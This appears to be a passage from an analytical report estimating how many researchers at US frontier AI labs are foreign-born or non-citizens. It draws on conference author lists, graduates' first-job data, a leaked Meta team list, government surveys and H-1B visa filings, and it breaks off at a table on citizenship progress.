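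The most obvious difference between conference author lists and a lab's permanent research staff is that the lists include students, while the staff includes few or none. In its visa scenarios for the 2019 data, MacroPolo calculated that sending home every international student would remove a little over 60 percent of the top-tier students in the United States and nearly 20 percent of the country's whole pool of researchers. Students were therefore about a third of the pool (20 divided by 60).

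The foreign-degree share among everyone else follows by subtraction. Foreign students account for about 20 of the 69 percentage points, which leaves 49 points for the two-thirds who were not students:

(69 − 20) / (100 − 33) = 49 / 67 ≈ 73%

Using MacroPolo's rounded figure of "two-thirds" instead of 69 percent gives 70 percent. This suggests that in 2019, researchers who had finished their studies were at least as likely as students to have a foreign first degree, so leaving out the students would not have lowered the overall share. Whether this still holds in 2025 is uncertain.

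Universities employed about 74 percent of CSET's leading researchers, whose foreign share may therefore differ from that of company researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers, 61 worked in industry, far more than on CSET's other two lists, and 69 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That compares with 71 of the 100 with the most papers and 77 of the 100 with the highest h-index. If company researchers had been mostly American, the most-cited list should have had a clearly lower foreign share than the other two, but its share was only slightly lower. This suggests that universities and companies had similar shares, though it is weak evidence about today's labs because it concerns a few dozen prominent people from the 2010s.

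The figures include researchers at overseas offices, so they are too high for the clearance question, which concerns staff at US sites. If one in twenty researchers at US institutions worked abroad in 2019, and all of them had foreign first degrees, the share with foreign first degrees among those in the US would have been 67 percent instead of 69. If one in five worked abroad, it would have been 61 percent. About one in twenty seems plausible for US institutions as a whole, since universities have few researchers overseas. The correction for Google could be larger than in either case, because so much of DeepMind is in London.

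Nearly everyone on a NeurIPS author list has a doctorate or is working toward one. MacroPolo found that most international researchers at US institutions in 2019 had first come to the country for graduate school. Engineers who went straight from college to a job did not take that route, so those at American labs are probably more often American. A lab that employs many of them should have a lower foreign share than the conference does. Hiring directly from abroad would raise a lab's foreign share, as would hiring immigrants who went to college in the United States.

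The labs' secrecy is the hardest problem, because no calculation from author lists can remove it. The most commercially valuable work on a frontier model rarely appears at a conference, and The Economist warns that America's leading talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive labs. This directly affects estimates of the foreign-born share in the United States. The Economist also says that researchers in China may have stronger reasons to present, since universities there often expect top conference papers from candidates for promotion, but this mainly affects comparisons between the two countries.

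Carnegie's ranking of institutions may reflect the change. Stan reports that Google contributed more authors than any other institution in 2022, but Peking University, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST held the top three places in 2025. The ranking alone doesn't show whether Google is publishing less of its work or the Asian universities have grown faster.

Conference data cover only the minority of a lab's researchers who publish, so they are consistent with a wide range of shares for the whole lab. Suppose a lab has 1,000 research staff, 200 of whom publish at NeurIPS, and 66 percent of those 200 have foreign first degrees, as in the 2025 count. If half of the other 800 also have foreign first degrees, the share for the whole lab is 53 percent. If three-quarters of them do, it is 73 percent.

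Staff who don't publish may resemble those who do, since they often come from the same doctoral programs and people move between teams that publish and teams that don't. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that about two-thirds of a lab's research staff with doctorates have foreign first degrees. Author lists offer almost no evidence about engineers without doctorates, and the share with foreign first degrees could well be lower among them.

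## Evidence from the companies' own teams

A few sources cover company staff directly, unlike conference author lists, which mix companies with universities and leave out lab employees who never publish. Fry and Glennon's data on graduates' first jobs is the most reliable of these sources but also the oldest. The most detailed recent data comes from a leaked list of Meta employees, whose source is anonymous.

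### First jobs after the doctorate

Fry and Glennon also recorded the first employers of the 2014 to 2018 AI graduates in their study. Six of the ten most common employers were companies. The table divides foreign first degrees into those from ten low- and middle-income Asian countries (nearly all these degrees are from India or China) and those from other foreign countries. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

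| Employer | Graduates hired | US first degree | Low- and middle-income Asia | Elsewhere abroad | All foreign | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 127 | 32% | 45% | 23% | 68% | ±8 points |
| Facebook (now Meta) | 66 | 33% | 55% | 12% | 67% | ±11 |
| Microsoft | 55 | 36% | 38% | 26% | 64% | ±13 |
| Amazon | 40 | 25% | 53% | 22% | 75% | ±13 |
| Apple | 23 | 22% | 30% | 48% | 78% | ±17 |
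| IBM | 21 | 52% | 24% | 24% | 48% | ±21 |

The first four companies hired 288 of these graduates, of whom 68 percent, give or take 5 points, had foreign first degrees. The differences among the four are no larger than chance would produce, and Apple and IBM hired too few people for their shares to be reliable. Fry and Glennon also tracked a wider group of 22 top employers, including Disney and Wells Fargo, which they took from lists of valuable and well-rated companies. The foreign share for that group works out to about 66 percent.

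Foreign first degrees were more common among these companies' hires than in the whole sample, where 52 percent of graduates had them. Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Harvard together hired 111 of the graduates, about half of whom had foreign first degrees. The gap between companies and universities is wider here than in CSET's data on highly cited researchers. If conference authors are split between companies and universities in the same way, the foreign share of those at companies is higher than the 66 percent that the 2025 data give for companies and universities together.

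Visas are part of the explanation. Foreign graduates in technical fields can work on a student visa for up to three years, and a postdoctoral job uses up some of the time they have to find an employer who will sponsor a longer stay. One student told Fry and Glennon that this made the postdoctoral route much riskier for foreigners, and an advisor had seen several former students join large firms that could handle visa problems. Internships probably matter too. Among the graduates from low- and middle-income Asia, 55 percent did an industry internship during their doctorates, compared with 27 percent of those with American first degrees.

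The visa explanation applies less well to small companies, which may be unwilling to pay for sponsorship. The table covers the parent companies of two frontier labs but has no direct data on the other three, because OpenAI was small in those years and Anthropic and xAI did not exist yet. A young lab may well have started with a lower foreign share than Google's. But OpenAI and Anthropic now employ thousands of people and can presumably afford immigration lawyers.

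The table also doesn't isolate AI researchers. It would include a graduate who used machine learning in a dissertation and then joined Amazon's advertising business, but not people whom Google hired straight from a university in Zurich or Beijing, or anyone without a doctorate. The market has also changed a great deal since 2018. Fry and Glennon think that stronger demand from industry may have made it easier for interns to get hired, and that uncertainty over visas may have discouraged some students from coming to the US. These two changes would push the foreign share in opposite directions.

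The survey behind the two corrections for the undergraduate proxy covered the same graduates as these data, so its error rates should fit this table better than they fit any other source. At the four largest hirers, 68 percent of the graduates have foreign first degrees, and the corrections give estimates of 70 and 84 percent for the share who grew up abroad.

### Meta's new hires

In June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in an internal memo that named 11 researchers who were joining it. All 11 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. Metz and Tan say the 11 were educated in other countries, while Fry and Glennon note that nearly all had doctorates from American universities. Both can be right if the researchers went to college abroad and then came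 to the United States for graduate school, which is the usual route.

The 11 were a very small part of the division. Zuckerberg wrote in the memo, obtained by Fortune (2025), that the division would include all of Meta's foundations, product and FAIR teams (FAIR is its long-standing research group), as well as a new lab. The 11 also exclude the two executives in charge, Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman. If both were US-born, the immigrant share of the 13 would be 85 percent.

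Meta hired seven of the 11 from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the hardware company Sesame, according to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*. If two-thirds of the researchers at those companies were immigrants and Meta had picked 11 at random, the chance that all 11 would be immigrants would be (2/3)¹¹, or about 1 percent. So either the immigrant share at those companies was well above two-thirds, or the researchers Meta wanted were more likely than average to be immigrants. The second explanation seems more plausible, which is a reason to be careful with any list of star hires.

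On July 19, 2025, someone who posts on X as Deedy shared a longer list, a spreadsheet of what he described as all 44 people in Meta's superintelligence team. Inshorts' *List claims to reveal names of 44 people in Meta's Superintelligence team* identifies him as a venture capitalist and reports that his source was an anonymous Meta employee. According to his summary, reproduced in Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*, half of the 44 were from China, 75 percent were first-generation immigrants, 75 percent had doctorates and 70 percent were researchers. About 40 percent had come from OpenAI, 20 percent from DeepMind and 15 percent from Scale AI, Wang's former company.

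None of this coverage says that Meta confirmed the list was genuine or complete, or explains how anyone determined where the 44 people came from. If the employee who compiled the spreadsheet went by names, they would have counted Chinese Americans like Wong, the Californian in the earlier example, as being from China. "First-generation immigrant" is also ambiguous, because some people use "first generation" for the first generation born in the new country. The percentages are all multiples of five, so they are probably rounded, and 75 percent of 44 could be 32, 33 or 34 people.

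Deedy's post described half of the team as "from China" and did not mention citizenship, but Neowin's article later calls that half Chinese nationals.

The list at least fits the other evidence. NDTV's *Names Of 44 People In Meta's Superintelligence Team Revealed* identifies two people of Indian origin on it. Together with the 22 from China, they make up 55 percent of the team, the same as the share of Facebook's earlier hires with first degrees from low- and middle-income Asia. Both groups are small, so the exact match is luck. The 44 probably include the 11 people Zuckerberg named. If so, 22 of the other 33, or two-thirds, were immigrants, which is also in line with Facebook's earlier hires.

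### Sample size and selection

If the 44 were the whole team and the list is accurate, the immigrant share of that team was simply 75 percent, and there is no sampling error to worry about. Sampling error matters when someone uses the team to estimate the share in a larger group, such as the research staff of all the frontier labs. The standard 95 percent interval for 33 out of 44 is:

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 44) = 0.75 ± 0.13

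This gives a range of 62 to 88 percent. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, is 61 to 85 percent. Half of the team is from China, and the Wilson interval for that share is 36 to 64 percent.

The 44 are far from being a random sample of the larger group, as these intervals assume. Meta sought out particular people, many of them at rival companies, and Deedy guessed that each was earning between $10 million and $100 million a year. Suppose 60 percent of the researchers at the frontier labs are immigrants, but an immigrant is twice as likely as a native to be on such a list. The list would then have 2 × 60 = 120 immigrants for every 40 natives, and 120 out of 160 is 75 percent. The table shows which true shares would produce the same 75 percent under other assumptions.

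| Immigrant's chance of being on the list, relative to a native's | True immigrant share |
|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 80% |
| Equal | 75% |
| 1.5 times | 67% |
| 2 times | 60% |
| 3 times | 50% |

The table's range is about as wide as the interval, but a longer list would narrow only the interval. With 4,400 names instead of 44, the margin of error would shrink to about one point, yet the true share could still be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent if Meta had chosen the names in the same way.

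The selection probably favored immigrants. Three-quarters of the people on the list have doctorates, and people with doctorates are probably more likely to be foreign-born than a lab's other engineers. Even among those with doctorates, immigrants may stand out to recruiters. In Fry and Glennon's data, graduates from low- and middle-income Asia had published an average of 8.3 papers by the end of their doctorates, other immigrants 5.8, and those with American first degrees 4.4. New hires also tend to recommend former colleagues and classmates, which could raise the share from whichever country the first few hires came from. However, immigrants waiting for a green card through an employer have a reason not to change jobs, which would lower their share of the list.

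Labs may also differ for reasons unrelated to Meta's recruiting. Metz and Tan report that a Chinese researcher, Yao Shunyu, left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. A joke for new AI staff at Meta was that they needed to know both Mandarin and Hack, the company's own programming language. These two anecdotes don't establish that the labs' staffing differs, but they are a reason not to apply Meta's figures to Anthropic.

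The list is better evidence about the core of a lab, the people rivals would pay such sums to hire. For research staff as a whole, 75 percent is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Coding the authors of a model report

Some labs publish a larger and less selective list when they release a model. They name the people who worked on it in a technical report or a system card, which is a document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests. An analyst can then code the list by looking up and recording where each person studied and worked.

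Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, did this for DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. DeepSeek's first five papers had 223 authors between them. Zegart and Johnston examined how many of the company's researchers had trained abroad, but the method would work equally well for an American lab.

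Author lists need cleaning before they can be used to count researchers. DeepSeek's V3 report lists 197 authors, but 30 worked only on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance, which together make up about a quarter of the list. Some names appear twice because the person had two roles. The R1 paper has two versions, and nine authors appear in only one. American system cards may need more work if they do not sort contributors by role.

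Zegart and Johnston then matched the names to career records in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research publications that links authors to the institutions they have published from. They found usable profiles for 211 authors and institutions for 201.

Some of these matches look doubtful. The study puts 15 DeepSeek authors at American institutions in 2025, including Boston Children's Hospital, a health-care company in Florida and the US arm of the drug maker Otsuka. Contributors to a Chinese language model seem unlikely to work at these three, and OpenAlex's software probably attached the publications of other people with the same names. Such errors would exaggerate how many DeepSeek researchers had worked in the United States. At an American lab they could exaggerate the foreign share, for instance if a US-born engineer named Wei Zhang were matched to the record of a surgeon of the same name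 in Wuhan. Fry and Glennon guarded against this when they used OpenAlex by accepting only profiles that matched a graduate's known institutions within a five-year window, and by discarding those with no publications in computer science.

Authors with no record also need care because they are not a random group. The ten DeepSeek authors with a profile but no institution had published an average of only four or five papers, which suggests that they were junior. At an American lab, the missing people would often be engineers who had never worked in a university, and the foreign-born share among them may well be lower. The safest approach is to calculate the share twice, first counting all of the missing people in the group being measured and then counting none of them. Zegart and Johnston found that 111 of the 201 authors with known institutions, or 55 percent, had spent their whole careers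 in China. With 22 authors missing, the true share could be anywhere from 50 to 60 percent.

The uncertainty grew when the same two researchers added DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models in an update that the Hoover Institution published in June 2026. The list grew to 356 authors, but only 271 had known institutions. Of those, 145 had worked only in China, so the share fell slightly, from 55.2 to 53.5 percent. By the same check, the true share could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent, depending on where the other 85 had worked, so the small fall is not evidence of a real change.

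OpenAlex doesn't record birthplace or first degrees, only the institutions on a person's publications. Someone who went to college in Shanghai and published nothing before starting a doctorate in Illinois would look American. An analyst studying an American lab would therefore have to look up first degrees on CVs, as the conference trackers do, and then correct for the errors that come from using the country of a first degree as a proxy for birthplace. The totals are also worth checking against the individual records. The full paper reports that 98 percent of the DeepSeek authors had been at a Chinese institution at some point, but a shorter version, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), gives 89 percent. The full paper names the four exceptions among the 201 authors, so the 89 is presumably a slip.

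The last step is to count staff at overseas offices separately, which matters most for Google DeepMind. An author list rarely shows where people work, so the analyst has to find each person's current city. Otherwise, staff abroad would inflate the foreign share, as they do in the conference data.

### What exists for the American labs

Nobody appears to have published a count like this for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Google DeepMind in 2025 or 2026. Zegart and Johnston came closest. They collected OpenAlex data on the 265 authors listed on the system card for OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, but compared only publication and citation counts and did not report where the authors came from.

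The average o1 author had 4,403 citations, but the median was only 338, so a few people account for most of the citations. DeepSeek's 211 authors averaged 1,059, with a median of 249. Zegart and Johnston conclude that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were more established than their counterparts at OpenAI. That conclusion depends partly on comparing the 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers, whose median was 501, with everyone on OpenAI's list. The medians for the two full lists are similar.

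The median o1 author had 16 publications. False matches may have inflated that number, but it suggests that most of the authors have a public record that an analyst could use to count origins. Finding out where the 265 earned their first degrees would be a modest project, with some checking of CVs. It would also avoid much of the selection problem in Meta's lists, since OpenAI credited these people for working on a model, not because a rival wanted to hire them.

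Anthropic has described its reliance on foreign staff only in general terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that, in its share filing, the company called talent one of its most important advantages and warned that changes in immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep qualified people.

Writers on immigration often use data on founders when they lack staff counts. Anderson (2026), in *Immigrants and U.S. Billion-Dollar Companies*, calculates that immigrants founded or cofounded 455 of 775 private American startups worth at least $1 billion, or 59 percent. The Institute for Progress' *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025) reports the same of 25 of the 42 American companies on a Forbes list of leading AI startups, or 60 percent. These figures are close to the estimates for research staff, but only by coincidence.

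Both counts include any company with at least one immigrant founder, so they produce a higher share than a count of individual founders would. In CSET's analysis of the 2019 Forbes list, two-thirds of the 50 companies had an immigrant founder, but only 53 of the 125 founders, or 42 percent, were immigrants. Most of the difference arises because companies often have several founders. If each founder has a 42 percent chance of being an immigrant, a company with three founders has an 80 percent chance of having at least one. Anthropic qualifies in both Anderson's count and the Institute for Progress's because one cofounder, Jack Clark, is from Britain.

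Even a correct count of founders would be weak evidence about the people they hired. OpenAI is counted because of three founders, Elon Musk, Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever. Anderson puts its staff at 5,000. Anderson lists Sutskever as Canadian, while the Institute for Progress lists him as born in the Soviet Union. Musk and Sutskever have left, so a clearance rule at OpenAI would not affect them.

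## What government surveys and visa filings show

Government surveys record where people were born and whether they are citizens, so there is no need to guess their origins from their first degrees or names. But the published results do not separate out AI researchers or identify employers, and the closest category is usually computer scientists with doctorates. Visa records list the employer, but they omit many of its foreign staff and count filings rather than individuals.

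### New doctorates

The Survey of Earned Doctorates is a yearly census of people finishing research doctorates at American universities. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a federal agency, publishes the results in *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. According to that report, temporary visa holders earned 61 percent of the 2024 doctorates in computer and information sciences, 54 percent in engineering and 51 percent in mathematics and statistics.

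These percentages exclude graduates who did not report their citizenship, about 4 percent of the total in science and engineering. If the same proportion of computing graduates did not report theirs, the true share on temporary visas was between 58 and 63 percent. A bigger problem for the clearance question is that NCSES groups permanent residents with citizens. The other 39 percent therefore includes green card holders as well as naturalized citizens, so the foreign-national and foreign-born shares of the class were both probably higher than 61 percent.

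The breakdown by country covers all fields together. NCSES's *Nearly Half of 2023 U.S. Doctorate Recipients with Temporary Visas* counts 19,393 temporary visa holders who earned doctorates in 2023, nearly half of them from China or India. Brazil and Nigeria, also among the leading countries, had fewer than 300 each. China and India may well have a larger share in AI, since they accounted for 55 percent of the foreign first degrees in Fry and Glennon's sample.

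Some of these graduates leave the country. NCSES (2025) found that 73 percent of the temporary visa holders who earned science and engineering doctorates from 2017 to 2019 were still in the United States about five years later. At that rate, about 45 of the 61 visa holders in a computing class of 100 would stay, and they would make up 53 percent of the graduates still in the country if all 39 others stayed. Computer scientists may be more likely to stay. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) cites a CSET finding that 87 percent of international students who finished computer science doctorates in 2017 intended to stay. If 87 percent did, the visa holders' share would be 58 percent.

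The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) reports a higher figure, 80 percent, for the international share of all full-time graduate students in computing in 2023. Most of those 113,633 students must have been in master's programs, because universities award only about 3,000 computing doctorates a year. The figure is therefore weak evidence about research scientists, though it may be relevant to engineers who joined a lab with a master's degree.

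### Computer scientists with doctorates

The National Survey of College Graduates covers graduates living in the United States, including those with foreign degrees. Using its data, the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) reports that in 2023, 57 percent of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates were born abroad and 71 percent were citizens. Since only 43 percent were born in the United States, another 28 percent must be citizens born abroad, or about half of the foreign-born. Treating all the foreign-born as non-citizens would put the share ineligible for a clearance at 57 percent instead of 29 percent.

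The board's definition of "foreign-born" includes people who were born abroad to American parents and were citizens from birth. In NCSES's *Citizenship status of foreign-born STEM workers* (2026), such people made up 62 percent of science and technology workers born in Germany, probably often because a parent was stationed there. For China and India, which matter most in AI, the share was about 1 percent.

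The Survey of Doctorate Recipients gives more detail, but only for people with American doctorates. The table converts the survey's 2023 counts into percentages. The degree-field rows come from NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*, and the occupation row comes from NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation and citizenship status*.

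| Group | Number employed | Native-born citizens | Naturalized citizens | Permanent residents | Temporary residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in computer science | 31,050 | 35% | 32% | 24% | 9% |
| Doctorate in electrical or computer engineering | 54,000 | 30% | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Doctorate in mathematics or statistics | 38,500 | 52% | 27% | 14% | 8% |
| Doctorate in physics | 43,050 | 53% | 29% | 12% | 5% |
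| Works as a computer or information scientist | 76,900 | 37% | 33% | 21% | 9% |

The last row implies that 63 percent of computer scientists with doctorates are foreign-born, compared with the board's 57 percent. Mathematicians explain most of the gap. Adding the survey's 48,650 mathematical scientists to the 76,900 computer scientists lowers the foreign-born share to 59 percent and raises the citizen share from 70 to 72 percent, which nearly matches the board's figures. The board's foreign-born share is still slightly lower, although it should be higher because it includes people with foreign doctorates. Sampling error may be the reason.

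The best comparison for a lab depends on its researchers' fields. If 60 percent of a lab's doctorates were in computer science, 20 percent in electrical or computer engineering, and 10 percent each in mathematics and physics, 63 percent of its doctoral staff would be foreign-born at the national rates for those fields. That is close to the two-thirds estimated from the conference lists, and it does not depend on the undergraduate proxy.

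CSET's 2019 figures allow a rough comparison with 2023. According to Hu's *A magnet for overseas talent, US might lose AI race*, they show that 59 percent of employed US computer scientists with doctorates were born abroad. If CSET's category included mathematicians, the 2023 equivalent is 57 percent, and the share has hardly changed. If it covered only computer scientists, the equivalent is 63 or 65 percent, depending on whether the definition uses occupation or degree, and the share has risen by four to six points.

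The citizenship figures are harder to apply to a lab than the birthplace figures. The surveys include people who immigrated decades ago, and immigrants normally become citizens only after years on a visa and then a green card. Lab researchers are presumably younger than the average computer scientist with a doctorate, so probably fewer than half of the foreign-born researchers have naturalized. In the table, 30 percent of computer scientists are not citizens, which is therefore likely near the low end of the range for a lab's doctoral staff. A figure near 60 percent, the share of new computing doctorates earned by temporary visa holders, would be plausible only if almost all of the lab's staff were recent graduates.

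Naturalization rates also vary by country of birth. In the NCSES data on science and technology workers at all levels of education, 51 percent of those born in China had naturalized, compared with 40 percent of those born in India. Two labs with the same foreign-born share could therefore have different shares of citizens.

### Computing workers in the Bay Area

The Census Bureau's American Community Survey records birthplace, citizenship, occupation and place of residence for a very large sample of households. Analysts can use it to study computing workers around San Francisco and San Jose, near the headquarters of most frontier labs, but they cannot use it to distinguish a researcher at Anthropic from a programmer at a payroll company.

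Published estimates for Silicon Valley are older or use broader categories than a lab's research staff. CSET's 2019 figure covers computer and mathematics professionals, 65 percent of whom Hu describes as "not US nationals". The figure probably refers to birthplace, however, since it is close to Lawfare's figure for the area's foreign-born tech workers. Nationally, only 28 percent of workers in science and engineering occupations were foreign-born in 2024, according to the National Science Board. Of those foreign-born workers, 29 percent were from India and 12 percent were from China.

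The Bay Area figures are useful mainly for engineers without doctorates, because conference lists contain almost no information about them. Nationally, the foreign-born share of science and engineering workers rises from 20 percent among those with only a bachelor's degree to 39 percent among those with a master's and 46 percent among those with a doctorate. This supports the assumption that a lab's engineers are more likely to be US-born than its research scientists. But if about two-thirds of Silicon Valley's computing workers are foreign-born, and most of them do not have doctorates, the difference between the two groups there may be small.

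### What visa filings record

An American company that hires someone on an H-1B visa leaves records with two departments. It first files a labor condition application with the Department of Labor, promising to pay at least the usual wage for the job. It then petitions US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) for approval to employ a particular person. To sponsor a green card, it often also has to get a labor certification by showing that it could not find a qualified American for the job.

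The table gives recent figures for the frontier labs and their parent companies. The 2026 application counts probably cover only part of the federal fiscal year, which ran from October 2025 through September 2026.

| Company | Labor condition applications | H-1B approvals | Green-card labor certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 239 (2026) | – | 2 filed in 2026, 8 in all |
| Anthropic | 252 (2026) | 219 (2021–2026) | None on record |
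| xAI | 49 (2026) | 47 (2025) | None on record |
| Meta | About 1,790 for new employment (first nine months of 2025) | 1,555 for initial employment (2025) | – |
| Google | About 4,030 for new employment (first nine months of 2025) | 1,050 for initial employment (2025) | – |

The application and certification counts for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are from their profiles on FrogHire, a website that compiles Labor Department records. The xAI approvals are from MyVisaJobs' page *X.Ai, Inc*, and the Anthropic approvals are those Rahman found. The Meta and Google figures are from the National Foundation for American Policy, with application totals calculated from its counts and percentages by occupation.

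Trackers do not always agree. FrogHire's growth rates imply that OpenAI filed 117 labor condition applications in fiscal 2025 and Anthropic filed 116. Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC* gives 165 for OpenAI in 2025, and Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC* gives 156 for Anthropic, but Ellis may be using calendar years. Trackers can also confuse companies that share a name. MyVisaJobs' page for xAI, which was founded in 2023, includes filings from 2017 to 2020 by an older company of the same name. All three green-card certifications on that page date from those years.

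About 77 percent of OpenAI's applications to sponsor workers and 81 percent of Anthropic's are for computing and mathematical jobs. The rest are for other staff, such as people in finance or sales. Meta filed 295 applications for new employment for computer research scientists, and Google filed 179. But these labels do not reliably identify researchers, because most of the applications at OpenAI and Anthropic use the vague title "member of technical staff", and an engineer who trains models could easily be listed as a software developer.

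Green-card labor certifications are rare at the labs, but more employees may be becoming permanent residents than these records show. Researchers with strong publication records can often apply as people of extraordinary ability or on national-interest grounds, and neither route requires a labor certification. Certification records can list a worker's citizenship, but OpenAI's eight filings are far too few to show where its staff come from.

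### Why filings are not headcounts

A company may need a new labor condition application when an employee renews a visa, changes roles or moves to another office, so one person can account for several applications. One application can also cover several people. The Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026) counted 409,668 certified applications nationwide and 844,209 requested positions in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, or about two positions per application.

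Many applications never lead to a hire, and no single ratio converts the number of applications into the number of approvals. Google had about 4,030 applications certified for new employment in nine months but only 1,050 approvals for initial employment in the full year. xAI had more approvals than applications in fiscal 2025, with 47 approvals and 40 applications.

H-1B approvals correspond more closely to individual people, but they still do not show how many H-1B workers a company has. The Pew Research Center points out that approvals typically last three years, so a single year's count misses people USCIS approved earlier. Adding up several years counts employees with renewals more than once. Some people also change their minds after approval or leave soon after they arrive.

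Counting only approvals for new employment would be especially misleading for a young lab. At xAI, 45 of the 47 approvals in fiscal 2025 were for people who already had H-1B status and were changing employers, and two were for new employment. The Meta and Google counts in the table exclude such transfers, so they could leave out many experienced researchers hired from rivals.

Many foreign researchers never appear in any of these counts. Recent graduates working on student visas and researchers on O-1 visas, which are for people of extraordinary ability, do not need a labor condition application. Some students never get an H-1B because the government awards most new ones by lottery. The Hoover Institution calculates that about one in five registrations for the 2021 to 2024 lotteries led to an approved petition, although some people had more than one registration.

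A few visa categories appear in one set of records but not the other. Labor condition applications also cover E-3 visas, for Australians, and H-1B1 visas, for citizens of Chile and Singapore. America Josh, a website for Australians in the United States, lists at least 25 E-3 filings by Anthropic since 2021. An employer does not have to petition USCIS for someone who gets an H-1B1 visa abroad (USCIS, 2026), so that person would be missing from the approval data.

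Policy can also change the number of filings even when the staff barely changes. In September 2025, the administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, mainly those for people coming from abroad. EMARKETER's *H-1B visa slowdown leaves tech competing for scarcer AI hires* reports that filings at Meta and Google fell by about half in the last three months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, which does not mean that half of their H-1B employees had left.

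By contrast, certified applications from the younger labs rose between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI (Business Today, 2026). *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026) suggests that the fee is trivial for a lab competing for a few hundred elite researchers. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026, though another court had upheld it. Anthropic's total staff was also growing rapidly, so the rise in its applications does not show that the foreign share of its workforce grew.

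### From filings to a floor

Filings can still give a number that a company probably has more non-citizen staff than. They work best for xAI, because MyVisaJobs separates the company's approvals by type and lists no renewals since xAI was founded.

1. **Count the approvals that could still be valid.** USCIS approved 47 petitions for xAI in fiscal 2025, 8 in 2024 and 1 in 2023, for a total of 56. All were for new employment or a change of employer, so they probably represent 56 different people.
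2. **Remove people who never started.** If 10 percent did not take the job, about 50 joined the company.
3. **Remove people who left or became citizens.** If that applies to 20 percent of those who joined, about 40 remained at the end of September 2025.

The 10 and 20 percent departure rates are assumptions, and higher rates would lower the minimum estimate. FrogHire puts xAI's staff at between 1,001 and 5,000, so 40 people would be roughly 1 to 4 percent of the company. That is far below the non-citizen share of computer scientists with American doctorates, which is 30 percent, probably mainly because the filings miss most non-citizens.

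Green-card holders alone could account for much of the gap. Among those computer scientists, permanent residents outnumber temporary residents by more than two to one. At that ratio, 40 visa holders would mean about 90 permanent residents, or about 130 non-citizens in all. The ratio may be lower at a company with younger staff, which would reduce the total, but the total also leaves out anyone at xAI on an O-1 or a student visa.

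## How long it takes foreign-born researchers to become citizens

A researcher who comes to the United States for a doctorate typically takes more than 15 years to become a citizen. In national surveys, about half of foreign-born computer scientists with doctorates are citizens. The share at a young lab is lower, and how much lower depends on when its researchers arrived and how many immigrants have naturalized after the same number of years.

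### From student visa to citizenship

Most of these researchers first come as students. CSET found that about 70 percent of the immigrants whom AI companies sponsored for green cards had studied at American universities. Their usual route has five stages:

1. **Student visa.** The F-1 visa lasts as long as the degree does, which for a doctorate is usually five or six years.
2. **Work permit.** Technical graduates can keep working on the student visa for up to three years, under Optional Practical Training. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, surveyed people with American AI doctorates, and 84 percent of the non-citizens working in the country had used it.
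3. **Temporary work visa.** An H-1B can normally be renewed once, for a total of six years, though people waiting for a green card can often extend it further. Companies compete for 65,000 new visas a year and another 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). The O-1 has no annual limit but a much higher standard.
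4. **Green card.** Whether an employer sponsors the researcher or the researcher applies alone, the wait depends mainly on country of birth.
5. **Naturalization.** Green-card holders must wait five years, or three if they are married to a citizen. They can apply 90 days early, as the National Immigration Forum notes.

The table adds up the years to citizenship for someone who arrives to start a doctorate. Only the last stage has a legal minimum. The other fast times are rough estimates of what a very strong candidate could hope for.

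| Stage | Fast | Typical |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate on a student visa | 4 years | 6 years |
| Work permit after graduation | 1 | 2 |
| H-1B or O-1 until the green card | 0 | 3 |
| Green card until citizenship | 5 | 6 |
| **Total since arrival** | **10** | **17** |

The six-year figure in the last row is the median for immigrants from Asia in the Migration Policy Institute's *Naturalized Citizens in the United States*. The median for all new citizens in 2023 was seven years.

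Lin, the hypothetical researcher from Wuhan who became a citizen in 2023, could have arrived in 2007, finished a doctorate in 2013, received a green card in 2017 and applied for citizenship in 2022. The whole process would have taken 16 years without any unusual delay.

Other routes can be shorter or longer. A researcher hired directly from London skips the first two stages and might become a citizen about ten years after arriving. Someone who comes for college needs about four more years than someone who comes for a doctorate. Years since arrival are therefore only a rough guide to citizenship unless the analyst also knows which route people took.

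### Citizenship by years since the doctorate

*The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) has the best data on actual progress through these stages. It uses a federal survey that recorded the immigration status, in February 2017, of foreign nationals who had earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities. The table, calculated from the published counts, gives the status of those still in the United States.

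| Doctorate earned | Approximate years since doctorate | Temporary visa | Green card | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
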